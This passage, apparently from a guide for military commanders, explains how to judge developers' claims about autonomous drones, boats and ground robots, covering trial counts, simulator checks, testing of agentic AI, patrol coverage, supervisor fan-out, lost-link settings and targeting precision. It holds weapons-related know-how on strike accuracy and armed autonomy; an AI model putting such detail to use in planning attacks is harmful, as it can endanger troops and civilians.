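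This supports the modest claim that one group of soldiers can manage such a mixture in a simulator. For questions about how formations perform, 13 soldiers in one formation are closer to a sample of one than of 13. The soldiers also had two weeks to practise, so if the harder missions came later, their growing skill could have hidden the extra workload. A soldier's rating of his own workload also doesn't show how many targets he missed. Seven years before this test, the Army used 30 soldiers in a virtual experiment, as *3rd virtual experiment informs future manned-unmanned teaming missions* (Aliotta, 2019) reported, but adding soldiers improves the sample only if they form more crews.

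Developers test to find faults while they are still cheap to fix. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes an October 2026 trial in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sent four ground robots over a range at Fort Knox, Kentucky. An operator received a tip about a simulated threat and sent the robots to look. One scouted ahead while the others waited, and then they moved up to cover it. They drove and detected targets by themselves, but a person had to approve the simulated rocket shot. The testers concluded that the robots were ready for deployment. The trial gives only limited support for that conclusion, because the agency that developed the robots also set the problem, and it did not plan to bring in a group of serving soldiers until December. The article also states that the robots cross rough ground at least as fast as any human driver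 could. Commanders want this kind of comparison, but the article does not specify the course, the speeds or the driver.

Ordinary soldiers find problems that engineers do not look for. In a July 2024 exercise, a cavalry platoon used two control vehicles to direct four robots and learned that it needed a third, according to the U.S. Army's *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* (2024). Breaking Defense (2021) reported that soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division delayed their mission by three hours during a mock battle because they heard buzzing and thought an enemy drone was nearby. The sound came from a drone hovering on a tether above a ground vehicle. A test of the drone's camera would not have revealed this problem. Neither exercise was a formal operational test, but both show why such tests use typical troops.

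Launched effects are small expendable drones that work in groups. According to DVIDS's *U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground supports milestone user test of launched effects*, the Army ran two years of developers' tests on them before a user test against simulated enemy defences. Soldiers' time is scarce, so it makes sense to remove the obvious faults first.

Combat records are realistic but have many gaps. Troops keep footage of hits more often than of misses, and nobody knows how many vehicles a drone flew past. The records may also cover a different technology from the one being judged. Ukraine's ground robots have done valuable work under fire, but people steer most of them, so their record is mostly evidence about remote control.

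### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose that the river drone fails on a share *p* of its watches, and that one watch does not affect the next. It then completes any one watch with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* watches in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that probability is below 5 per cent, a drone with that failure rate would seldom produce such a clean record, and the testers can rule the rate out at 95 per cent confidence. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives:

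n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Rounded up to whole trials, the formula gives these numbers:

| To show a failure rate below | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A commander without a calculator can divide three by the failure rate she wants to rule out and get nearly the same answer.

Solving the formula for the failure rate shows that the developer's 20 clean watches rule out only rates above about 14 per cent. A drone that fails on one watch in ten would still get through 20 watches without failing about one time in eight. The developer has told the truth, but the drone could still fail on one of the brigade's watches every two or three days.

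A single failure does not rule out a system, but testers then need more trials to show that it is reliable. Showing a failure rate below 5 per cent takes 59 trials with no failures, 93 with one, and 124 with two. Testers should fix the number of trials beforehand, because if they can stop whenever the results look good, they will sometimes stop after a lucky run.

The relevant row of the table depends on the consequences of a failure. If the river drone fails, the brigade loses six hours of pictures, and the commander might accept a failure rate of 5 per cent. For a weapon that might fire on friendly troops, even 0.1 per cent could be too high. At four watches a day, one drone would need more than two years to fly 2,995 watches, and the developer would almost certainly have changed the software by then.

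The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Twenty watches in one calm, dry week count as fewer than 20 independent trials, because whatever kept the drone from failing on Monday probably did so on Tuesday too.

### Telling the drone from the crew

Comparisons need more trials than people tend to expect. Suppose the drone succeeds on 18 of 20 watches and a remote crew on 16 of 20. The drone appears to be ten percentage points better, but with so few trials, the margin of error on that difference is about 22 points either way, so the drone might be anywhere from 12 points worse to 32 points better.

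The usual approximation for the number of trials in each arm, where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two success rates, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 5 per cent significance: if the two systems were equally good, the test would wrongly find a difference one time in 20. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For success rates of 90 and 80 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or 196, so testers need about 200 trials in each arm, 400 in all. Smaller differences take many more trials to detect because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Telling 85 per cent from 80 takes about 900 trials in each arm.

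The brigade commander's claim is harder to prove than "the drone is better" because she asked for an advantage of at least ten percentage points. Suppose the drone is actually right in 90 per cent of its reports and the crew in 70 per cent. A test would then need about 135 independent reports from each to have an 80 per cent chance of proving her claim at the 90 per cent confidence she chose.

But reports from the same watch are not independent, because they share the same light, smoke and enemy. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of reports per watch and *r* measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With ten reports per watch and an *r* of 0.3 (both invented), the multiplier is 3.7, so each arm needs 500 reports instead of 135, or 50 watches. Flying both arms' watches one after another around the clock would take 25 days.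 A brigade in contact with the enemy could hardly spare that time, but a test unit could.

Testers can reduce the number of runs they need by recording how many minutes passed before the commander heard about each vehicle, which gives more information per watch than a pass or fail result. They can also give the same recorded footage to the software and to an analyst, so that differences between scenes do not affect the comparison. This tests only recognition, because the analyst cannot steer the camera.

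### Which conditions the testers sampled

A test supports a claim only about conditions like those it sampled. At the river, a watch may come by day or night, with or without smoke, with the enemy's vehicles under netting or in the open, and with the link up or jammed, which makes 16 combinations. To show a failure rate below 5 per cent in every combination, testers would need 944 clean watches, 59 for each. If they instead spread 59 watches evenly across all 16, each combination would get three or four, and four clean watches rule out only failure rates above about 53 per cent.

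Designed experiments need fewer runs because they change several conditions at once. With a suitable set of eight of the 16 combinations, testers can estimate the separate effects of darkness, smoke, netting and jamming, because each appears in half of the runs and is balanced against the others. However, they can't distinguish some joint effects. In the standard eight-run plan, they could not tell whether a bad result came from smoke and netting together or from darkness and jamming together. If the commander suspects that smoke and netting are much worse together than separately, she should ask the testers to run every combination of those two conditions.

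Testers also have to choose between sampling common conditions and dangerous ones. A sample that matches the expected weather gives a fair average, but it may contain hardly any of the rare conditions in which the drone does worst. It is usually better to test the bad conditions more heavily and report the results for each condition separately, so that the commander can work out an average for her own sector.

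Her average may differ widely from the developer's, even with the same software. The river drone gets nine in ten reports right in clear weather and five in ten under smoke and netting. If four-fifths of the test reports came from clear weather, the developer can honestly claim 82 per cent. If half of the reports at her crossing come from smoke and netting, she should expect 70 per cent. Once the enemy learns that smoke and netting work and uses them at every crossing, she should expect 50 per cent.

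A new enemy is a harder problem than new weather because an enemy looks for the drone's weak points, so the drone's worst result can matter more than its average. A red team, a group whose job is to defeat the system by any means a real opponent could use, gives a better idea of that worst result than troops who follow a script. New terrain is difficult for a different reason, which is that it may lack the cues the software relies on. Software trained on dry ground may have learned to find tanks partly by their dust or sharp shadows, which are absent on a wet riverbank. No number of error-free watches in the desert can show how well the drone will do in river mist, so the commander needs at least a small local trial before she relies on the desert result.

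### Checking a simulator against live runs

Because there are so many combinations to cover, testers use simulators. The Army Research Laboratory uses them to see how robots respond to terrain, sensor inputs and threats before live testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Research Lab Demos AI & Soldier-Autonomous Teaming*. Simulators can also add forces to a live exercise. For a July 2026 experiment at Fort Irwin, California, more than 100 people connected live troops, simulators with people at the controls, and computer-generated units in one environment, according to DVIDS's *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*. The simulated units stood in for neighbouring friendly divisions and for enemy forces that the Army could not otherwise have reproduced at that scale.

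The Army was testing a command network, and a simulated division is useful for that if it sends realistic messages in realistic numbers. Testing vehicle recognition requires a far more detailed simulation. Simulated smoke has to confuse the river drone's software the same way real smoke does, and it may fail to do that even if it looks convincing to a person.

To check a simulator, testers record what it predicts for certain missions, fly those missions for real, and compare the results. They should decide in advance how large a gap they will accept. Suppose the river simulator predicts that 90 per cent of the drone's reports will be correct in clear weather and 70 per cent in smoke. Live flights then produce 50 reports in each condition. In clear weather, 44 are correct, close to the predicted 45. In smoke, 25 are correct, well below the predicted 35. If the prediction were right and the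 reports were independent, a gap that large would occur less than one time in a hundred. The testers can keep using the simulator for clear weather, with some caution because 50 reports are few, but they should discard its results for smoke.

Engineers will probably respond by adjusting the simulated smoke until the prediction falls to 50 per cent. That may be a real improvement, but the runs they used to adjust the model can't also confirm it. They need new flights in smoke, ideally at another site. Even a well-checked simulator is trustworthy only near the conditions of the live runs, so if nobody flew at night, its night results remain a prediction.

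### Systems that plan their own steps

Agentic AI systems, which choose their own steps, call other software and remember earlier work, are harder to test than the river drone, which does a fixed job. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network and promised rigorous testing. Its AI agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) asked how much confidence current test methods can justify in agentic systems.

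They reviewed 240 documented test practices and found eight assumptions behind them, in four groups:

- Testers can describe in advance roughly what the system may do, what information it will receive and what it will connect to.
- The system behaves repeatably, keeps the same objectives and stays the same as the version they tested.
- Tests of the parts predict how the assembled system will behave.
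- An operator can follow what the system is doing and step in.

Agentic systems weaken all eight assumptions. An agent that keeps a memory differs from week to week even if nobody has updated it. It may consult a source that did not exist during the test. Each output becomes the input to the next step, so small errors can build up. If an agent got each of 20 steps right 99 per cent of the time and never caught its own mistakes, it would complete the whole task correctly only about 82 per cent of the time.

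According to Richard and colleagues, justified confidence needs a claim, evidence, and an argument for why evidence from the test applies to the system in the field. They say agentic systems weaken that argument, so a developer can follow every procedure, produce accurate results, and still have no good reason to expect the same behaviour on operations. They think that, given mature methods, testing can still support narrower claims, but not a general claim that an agent is reliable. For example, a developer might show that the agent stays inside a bounded mission, that separate software blocks certain actions while the agent runs, or that its results vary from run to run by a known amount.

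The paper reviews methods and does not test any agent, so it cannot show how often these weaknesses cause failures. It also does not settle whether operators can supervise agents effectively, and it excludes simpler machine learning, which probably includes the river drone's vehicle recognition. Scout AI's chain of models is much closer to the systems the paper describes. A commander with such a system should ask for the logs of whole missions, including the tools the agent used and the orders it passed on, because the agent may have reached a correct final answer through faulty steps.

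### Who does the testing

The main current guidance is in two Pentagon documents, the 2025 guidebook for developers' tests and the 2024 manual for operational tests. Systems that use generative AI are the hardest to test, but they have the least guidance because the manual doesn't cover that technology. They include many agents, such as the ones built on large models in Scout AI's strike.

The Pentagon has also reduced the office that would check them. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the armed services' tests of major systems and reports to Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. He wrote in a memo that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that were not required by law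 and slowed the delivery of weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed called the decision reckless and damaging to oversight.

The services run most of the tests themselves, so testing continues even with a smaller central office, and some of that office's work may well have duplicated theirs. But a smaller office has fewer people to challenge a service that wants its own programme to succeed, and the workload is likely to grow. In its budget request for fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon asked for about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from roughly $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts, a legal blog. The same request would cut the test office's budget by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reported.

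Reed and Senator Chris Coons want to give the office more to do. Their bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, would make the director ensure that autonomous weapons, whichever route the Pentagon used to buy them, work as anticipated against adversaries who adapt. The senior review before fielding would be valid for three years. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the text into its draft of the annual defence bill, but it was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the draft.

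The Coons-Reed bill would also give legal force to the comparison with human control. It would exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors if the defense secretary determines that it is safer and more reliable for its intended use than reviewed alternatives under continuous human supervision. He would have to notify Congress, and any of the defense committees could object within 30 days. The clause doesn't specify what he must measure, how many trials he needs or how confident he must be, so he could in principle base his decision on 20 clean runs. Like the directive, the bill exempts unarmed platforms such as the river drone.

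### Learning in the field

Full testing can take longer than the war allows. Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, retired Army leaders whose analysis Military Times summarised, argue that the Army should not wait for perfect technology. They want brigades to train with large numbers of autonomous systems at their home bases, find the failures and refine their tactics before going to the Army's combat training centres.

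The arithmetic supports them, since one drone needs two years to fly 2,995 watches but 50 drones need about 15 days. Soldiers in many units will also meet more kinds of weather, terrain and mishap than any test plan contains, and will be using the current software. Richard and colleagues similarly argue that some evidence about agentic systems can come only from service, so the decision to field them has to stay under review, with a named owner for whatever remains uncertain and set conditions under which old evidence no longer counts.

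But field use produces evidence only if somebody records what was actually there as well as what the drone reported. The artillery officer can check the vehicles that the drone reports, but he never hears about the ones it misses. To find those, the brigade has to search some stretches of riverbank by other means, choosing them at random and not only when something looks wrong. Without these searches, even 3,000 watches would not show how often the drone misses a vehicle.

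The strength of the argument also depends on how much harm a failure would do. Rowland and Hester propose to learn in training, where a robot that drives into a ditch wastes an afternoon. Their case does not extend to learning in combat with a weapon that selects its own targets, because its mistakes may harm friendly troops or civilians. The risk from an unarmed drone falls between the two. The brigade commander could start using it over the crossing now, as a prompt for other sensors, and gather the counts that the developer's 20 watches did not provide.

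### What to ask for

Before she relies on the developer's two pages, she should ask for five things.

- **Raw counts.** "95 per cent accurate" could mean 19 correct reports out of 20 or 950 out of 1,000. At 95 per cent confidence, 19 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 75 per cent to nearly 100, and 950 out of 1,000 with one from about 93 to 96. She needs the counts separately for each condition.
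- **Excluded runs.** Testers sometimes have good reason to discard a run, for example because a target vehicle broke down. They should have written the rule beforehand, and someone other than the developer should have applied it. If the developer left out five watches and all five were failures, the record is 5 failures in 25 and not 0 in 20. She should also ask about whole series that never reached the report. With a drone that fails on 14 per cent of its watches, a developer who flew ten series of 20 would have about a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one perfect series to show her.
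- **The software version.** She should compare the version in the test with the one on the drone she will receive, because an update can change how it behaves. The same goes for the camera and the settings, including how sure the software must be before it reports a vehicle.
- **Who ran the test.** This includes who chose the site, who flew or supervised the drone, who played the enemy and who marked the reports right or wrong. Company engineers at the controls may have rescued the drone from problems that would defeat her own soldiers.
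- **Who paid.** A test range that depends on the developer for its next contract has a reason to be kind, even if its staff are honest. If the developer paid, she should ask whether it could have stopped the testers from publishing a bad result.

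## Judging persistence

Endurance is how long a vehicle can stay out. Coverage is how long it spends doing its task, such as watching a crossing. Developers tend to quote endurance because it is easy to measure and is always the larger number, but a commander needs to know coverage. A drone that flies for 20 hours and spends four of them travelling provides at most 16 hours of coverage, and less if cloud hides the ground.

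### The coverage calculation

Suppose that a large drone flies from an airfield two hours away from the area it watches (the figures are invented). In each 24-hour cycle it spends 16 hours on station, meaning over that area, 4 hours in transit, and 4 hours on the ground while a team refuels and inspects it. It is fit to fly 75 per cent of the time. The number of aircraft needed for one continuous watch is:

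aircraft = cycle length / (hours on station × availability) = 24 / (16 × 0.75) = 2

Two aircraft are enough only on average, because faults occur at random. If each aircraft is fit on three days in four, independently of the other, both are fit on 56 per cent of days, one on 38 per cent and neither on 6 per cent. Two fit aircraft cover the whole day with eight hours to spare, but those hours cannot be saved for a day when one aircraft is broken, so average coverage is 81 per cent. A third aircraft raises it to 94 per cent and a fourth to 98. This may be one reason why a typical Reaper patrol has four aircraft, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*.

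The 75 per cent figure is realistic for some aircraft. C4ISRNET's *Unmanned aircraft could provide low-cost boost for Air Force’s future aircraft inventory* gives mission-capable rates of around 75 per cent for the RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large high-altitude reconnaissance drone, and near 90 per cent for the Reaper. At 90 per cent the formula gives 1.67 aircraft, so the buyer still needs two.

Replacing an aircraft's pilot with software changes none of these terms. The fuel tank is the same size, the airfield is just as far away, and the mechanics have the same work to do. If a developer's autonomous drone stays up longer, it probably has a bigger battery or a better wing, and a remote operator could fly that drone too.

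Flying hours also overstate coverage. The Air Force counts its drone patrols in "combat lines", which include the time spent flying to and from the target area, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020). The large drone in the example would log 20 flying hours for every 16 hours on station.

Remotely piloted aircraft already have much of the persistence that advocates attribute to autonomy. CSIS found that the Reaper fleet peaked at just under 1,500 flying hours per aircraft per year, while crewed reconnaissance aircraft typically flew 400 to 800. But that peak is only about four hours a day. The average presumably includes aircraft in repair or used for training, so a commander should ask how many hours a whole fleet flew over several months, as well as how long one aircraft once stayed up.

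The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) compared the Global Hawk drone with the P-8, a crewed Navy patrol aircraft, in *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems*. The Global Hawk's recurring costs per flying hour were 38 per cent lower, but its life-cycle costs, which include buying the aircraft, were only 17 per cent lower. The gap narrows because CBO expected the drones to have shorter lives, which spreads the price of each over fewer hours. Acquisition Talk's *CBO compares cost of UAS and manned ISR aircraft* (2021) puts the life-cycle costs at about $35,200 per flying hour for the Global Hawk and $42,300 for the P-8. If the Global Hawk spent only 16 of every 20 flying hours on station, each hour on station would cost $44,000. People on the ground control the Global Hawk, so the comparison shows how moving the crew out of the aircraft affects costs, but not what autonomy would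 save.

### Crews for a continuous patrol

Autonomy can, however, change how many people a patrol needs. CSIS counts 108 people for a Reaper or Predator patrol, with 49 in the mission control element and 59 in the forward team that launches and recovers the aircraft. This total excludes the analysts who study the video, because their number depends on how much video arrives, not on who flies the aircraft.

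The Air Force decided in 2008 that it needed ten pilots to keep one Predator patrol flying around the clock, and it later applied the same ratio to the Reaper, according to GAO's *Air Force* (2014). A week has 168 hours, so each of the ten pilots would spend about 17 hours a week at the controls and the rest of their working time on briefings and training, with some left for leave. Officials told GAO that ten was probably too few because the study behind it had left out tasks such as launch and recovery. Units actually had between 7 and 8.5 pilots per patrol and at times only 6, who would each have to spend 28 hours a week at the controls.

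A shortage of crew limited coverage, and buying more aircraft would not have fixed it. GAO reported that in September 2019 the Air Force had vacancies in 20 per cent of its funded posts for attack drone pilots and 28 per cent of those for sensor operators, who work the cameras.

The ten two-person crews account for only 20 of the 108 people each patrol needs, so automating their work would save relatively few. If software let one crew supervise four Reapers, each patrol would need 5 crew members instead of 20, and the total would fall by 14 per cent, to 93. People would still have to fuel, repair and launch the aircraft. The saving would be proportionally larger for a small drone that two soldiers can carry and launch, because most of its staff are the people flying it. Recognition software may replace more analysts than pilots, so the commander should ask the developer which jobs the system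 would eliminate.

### Attention on a long watch

A full crew can still miss a vehicle. In an experiment published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked men to watch a pointer that moved around a blank clock face in small, regular steps. Occasionally it jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key. They missed roughly one jump in six in the first half-hour of a two-hour session and more than one in four after that. This decline largely disappeared when men alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest.

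A supervisor of autonomous vehicles has even less to do. In 2013 Mary Cummings and colleagues published an experiment in which volunteers supervised several simulated uncrewed vehicles for four hours. The software needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and they were distracted for almost half the time. Yet four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the session, and the second-best did well by checking the screen periodically. These results suggest that designers should help supervisors return to the task instead of expecting constant attention.

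Both experiments used artificial tasks, and soldiers whose friends are on the far bank have more reason to stay alert. But fatigue can make them less alert, and many Reaper pilots linked their constantly rotating shifts to poor sleep, according to C4ISRNET's *Air Force doesn’t have enough drone pilots or sensor operators, GAO says*. The brigade can measure how alertness changes during a watch by recording how many vehicles its crews find each hour.

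Software has an advantage on long watches because it examines the last image of the night the same way as the first. But software that can't recognise a tank under netting will miss it all night. A fair test compares the software with a crew that swaps its watcher every half-hour, since rotation may restore much of the attention a single watcher loses, without any new software.

### How many vehicles one person can supervise

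Robotics researchers call the largest number of vehicles that one person can handle the fan-out. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person needs to check it and set it going again:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a river drone can work alone for nine minutes and then needs three minutes of attention. The fan-out is 9 / 3 + 1, or four, because the supervisor can attend to three other drones in the nine minutes before the first one needs her again. For a vehicle under continuous remote control, the neglect time is zero, so the fan-out is one.

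Four is an upper limit, and conditions can quickly lower it. If smoke produces so many doubtful reports that each drone needs attention after three minutes, the fan-out drops to two. Even in clear weather, if the supervisor takes a minute to remember what each drone was doing, the interaction time rises to four minutes and the fan-out falls to 3.25, which in practice means three drones. The formula also works only if the drones need attention at different times. In an enemy attack, all of them may report at once, and the supervisor will fall behind when the reports matter most. A developer who claims that one person can supervise four drones should therefore demonstrate it on a night when many reports arrive together.

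Forces in the field mostly still need about one operator for each machine. Bidochko (2026) writes in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that each additional drone in Ukraine generally requires another operator. According to Military Times, an American army brigade cannot expand its use of uncrewed vehicles if each one needs a soldier continuously controlling it.

### The break-even point

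Autonomy can also add coverage when the link is down. Suppose the link works 70 per cent of the time, and the software finds 85 per cent as many vehicles as a person with a working link would. If vehicles arrive evenly through the day, a remote operator finds 70 per cent of the vehicles that a permanently connected one would, and the autonomous system finds 85 per cent. Over 24 hours on station, that is equivalent to 16.8 hours of connected human watching for the remote system and 20.4 for the autonomous one.

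The software and the remote crew find equal numbers of vehicles when the link's availability equals the software's detection rate relative to a person's, here 85 per cent. If the link works 95 per cent of the time, the crew finds more. At the river crossing, where jamming cuts the link for about half of each watch, the software matches the crew if it finds about half as many vehicles as a person would with a working link.

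A third arrangement, in which a person watches whenever the link is up and the software takes over when it is down, does better than both. It finds 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.85, or 95.5 per cent. That is about ten percentage points more than the software alone, but it requires a full crew. Although a commander who is short of people might decline it, the developer should still include it in the comparison.

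Changes in three assumptions can move the break-even point:

- **Tired crews.** If long watches reduce the crew to 90 per cent of what a fresh person would find, remote control reaches only 63 per cent at the same link availability. The break-even point rises to about 94 per cent.
- **Reports that arrive late.** An autonomous drone can't transmit through jamming either. If the commander needs hourly reports and the drone spends 20 minutes of each jammed hour flying out of the jamming and back, it watches for only two-thirds of that time. Its total falls from 85 to about 77 per cent, and the break-even point falls to about 79.
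- **An enemy who chooses his moment.** If he jams the link in order to cross, 60 per cent of his vehicles might arrive during the 30 per cent of the time when it is down. The remote crew would then find 40 per cent of them, although its link still works for 70 per cent of the day.

The timing of the enemy's jamming probably matters most at a river crossing, so the staff should compare the times of past jamming and past crossings before they use an average. They should also measure the software's detection rate in smoke, which the enemy may lay while jamming.

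### What a vehicle does when the link fails

A system's lost-link behaviour determines how much coverage continues when the link is interrupted. If the commander does not choose this behaviour before launch, the system will use the factory setting.

| Behaviour | When it suits | What to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base, or to where the link last worked | The vehicle is valuable and can do little alone | How long the link must be down first; a route and height that friendly air defences know; whether to turn back if the link recovers |
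| Loiter in one place | Interruptions are short | Where and how high; the time limit; what to do when time or fuel runs out |
| Continue the mission | The software can do the task alone | Which functions may continue; the boundary of the area; the finishing time; what to do if satellite navigation fails too |
| Abort by landing, ditching or stopping | The vehicle can't navigate safely or may leave its area | Where it may come down; what data to erase; who recovers it |

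Returning is safer for the vehicle, but it gives the enemy an easy way to end the watch. If the large drone in the coverage example flew all the way home after one minute of jamming, it would lose at least four hours of coverage. Waiting longer before turning back, or returning only as far as the edge of the jamming, would save most of that time.

A commander can order these behaviours in sequence. The brigade commander might order the river drone to continue along its route and store its reports for 40 minutes, then fly outside the jamming to transmit, and go home only when its battery reaches a set reserve. If it also loses satellite navigation, it should leave the area on a compass heading that keeps it away from the neighbouring brigade.

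An armed vehicle needs a separate order for its weapon, because permission to keep flying doesn't include permission to keep attacking. The Department of Defense requires semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to be designed so that they can't select and engage new targets by themselves if communications fail. For an autonomous weapon, the commander should state how long it may keep attacking without contact, since the people who launched it can't stop it if friendly troops arrive.

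To test these settings, the staff can cut the link without warning at different points of a training flight and count the minutes of coverage lost each time.

### Long operation at sea

Ships offer the longest unattended missions because they can float while they wait. In 2019 a Saildrone, a small uncrewed research vessel, sailed around Antarctica in 196 days. Wind drove it, solar panels ran its instruments, and people on shore could send it a new course by satellite. Most of its endurance came from the wind and a simple hull, and a commander could use both without software that recognises targets.

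Larger ships have engines to maintain. The Pentagon announced in 2021 that Nomad, a converted commercial vessel, had travelled 4,421 nautical miles from the Gulf Coast to California, 98 per cent of them in autonomous mode. That is strong evidence that software can steer a ship for long distances, although about 88 nautical miles were not in autonomous mode. The distance doesn't show how long the engines would run without an engineer or how well the ship could watch for an enemy.

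Most of the US Navy's uncrewed platforms still need a controller all the time, according to AFCEA's *The U.S. Navy Breaks New Ground With Unmanned Autonomy*. The article describes a 2025 demonstration in which three uncrewed boats used onboard software to detect and classify simulated threat vessels, passed the contact to one another and moved together to intercept. This shows that boats can do more on their own than steer, but the article does not give the length of the demonstration.

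### Ukrainian ground robots

The best-known long watch by an armed ground robot was conducted by remote control. Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps said that a single Droid TW 12.7, a tracked robot with a heavy machine gun, defended an intersection for 45 days in the summer of 2025. Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) reported that the operator sat about 10 kilometres away and used drones overhead to see where to look. ArmyInform's *Our terminator* (2025) reported that the corps lost nobody in the operation and released video of it that December.

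The robot's 45 days at its post included breaks for servicing every two days. These took about four hours at first and two after the unit bought more batteries, the unit's commander said in an interview relayed by Charter 97 (2026). If those hours include all of its time away, the robot was present for 92 per cent of each two-day cycle at first and 96 per cent later. This coverage was excellent, and the extra batteries improved it without any change to the software. The commander also said that the robot replaced three to six soldiers and mattered most in fog, rain and snow, when aerial drones could not scout, according to Nasha Niva. These claims all come from the unit and its parent corps, and they describe one position where the link evidently held.

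Most Ukrainian ground robots carry supplies or evacuate people. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, these jobs make up about 19 of every 20 ground-robot tasks and combat only 2 per cent, Bidochko reports. Time on duty is a poor measure for a supply robot. Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* describes one that made 18 trips in a month and was moving for 88.5 hours, about 12 per cent of the time. Its commander would care more about how many loads arrived. One officer said that in some conditions Russian drones and rough ground stop robots from reaching their destination four times out of five, so each delivery would take five attempts on average.

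The head of Ark Robotics, a company that makes such robots, estimates that at most 1 per cent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. According to Bidochko, most systems sold as autonomous follow a set path or avoid simple obstacles while an operator makes the important decisions. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* calls fully autonomous warfare an aspiration and finds that partial autonomy is most advanced in the air. An analyst told Washington Technology that some of the restraint is deliberate, because civilians still live near the front and Ukrainians oppose letting ground robots decide to kill.

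Dependence on a remote operator is a disadvantage on long trips because the link can fail. Supply and evacuation routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres or more through ground watched by Russian drones. One mission can need hours of uninterrupted control, and losing the video link can leave a robot stuck in a crater. In March 2026 a robot took 12 hours to fetch a wounded soldier from about 12 kilometres away. A drone hit the robot and it briefly lost communications, but the soldier survived. If a link had a 5 per cent chance of failing in any given hour (an invented figure), only 54 per cent of 12-hour missions would finish without an interruption.

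The Institute for the Study of War (2025) noted that AI could remove a drone's need to communicate with its operator, but that integrating it is slow and expensive. Ukrainian developers are therefore working on narrower functions, including navigating without GPS and continuing or returning after losing the link. These would let an operator leave a robot alone for part of its journey. If each robot needs a five-minute check and can then be left for 20 minutes, one operator can in principle run five robots instead of one.

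## Judging precision

When developers call a system precise, they may mean that its weapon lands close to the aim point, that it identifies the right object, or that it does little harm to the people and buildings around the target. A system can do well at one of these and badly at another. For example, a missile can land exactly where it was aimed but hit the wrong house if the system misidentified the target.

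The river drone carries no weapon, but the brigade needs all three kinds of precision from it. Its coordinates have to be accurate enough to aim the guns, the vehicles it reports have to be military, and the artillery officer needs to know who else is on the riverbank before he fires.

### Distance from the aim point

Engineers usually describe a weapon's accuracy by its circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half of the shots land. If the errors are the same size in every direction, follow the usual bell curve and centre on the aim point, this formula gives the share of shots that land within a distance *r*:

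share within r = 1 − 0.5^((r / CEP)²)

With a CEP of 10 metres, 94 per cent of shots land within 20 metres, but only 16 per cent land within 5. A commander who wants to hit a bunker entrance therefore needs a CEP much smaller than the entrance's distance from the nearest house.

A developer can make a weapon's circular error probable (CEP) look better by measuring from the centre of the cluster of impacts instead of from the target, which hides the error of a weapon that always lands 15 metres to the left. Leaving out drones that crashed on the way also improves the figure, just as leaving out abandoned watches made the remote crew look better.

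Errors in locating a target add to errors in hitting it. If the two are independent, the combined CEP is the square root of the sum of the squared CEPs. Suppose, for illustration, that the river drone's coordinates have a CEP of 40 metres and the brigade's guns have one of 30, which gives a combined CEP of 50 metres. Guided shells with a CEP of 5 metres would reduce it only to about 40, because the error in the coordinates would remain. To measure the drone's share of the error, the staff can park vehicles at surveyed points and compare the drone's reported coordinates with the true positions, both with satellite navigation working and with it jammed.

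### Right and wrong alarms

An observer, whether software or a person, can report a real target (a true positive) or miss it (a false negative). It can also report a harmless object as a target (a false positive, or false alarm) or correctly pass over it (a true negative). Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the observer reports. Specificity is the share of harmless objects that it passes over.

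Suppose that an area contains 1,000 objects, of which 20 are targets. A machine has a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent. A remote operator has a sensitivity of 85 per cent and a specificity of 99. These invented figures give the following results, rounded to whole objects:

| | Machine | Remote operator |
|---|---|---|
| Targets reported | 19 | 17 |
| Targets missed | 1 | 3 |
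| False alarms | 49 | 10 |
| Harmless objects passed over | 931 | 970 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 28% | 63% |

The machine finds two more targets, but nearly three-quarters of its alarms are wrong. It mistakenly flags 5 per cent of the 980 harmless objects, which gives 49 false alarms, more than twice the number of targets.

If 900 of the 1,000 objects are targets, as they might be in an enemy assembly area, the same machine correctly reports 855 targets and raises 5 false alarms, so more than 99 per cent of its alarms are right. The operator raises one false alarm but misses 135 targets, while the machine misses 45. Most commanders would now prefer the machine because the area contains a higher share of targets, although neither the machine's error rates nor the operator's have changed.

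The general formula for the positive predictive value, where *b* is the base rate (the share of objects that are targets), is:

PPV = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

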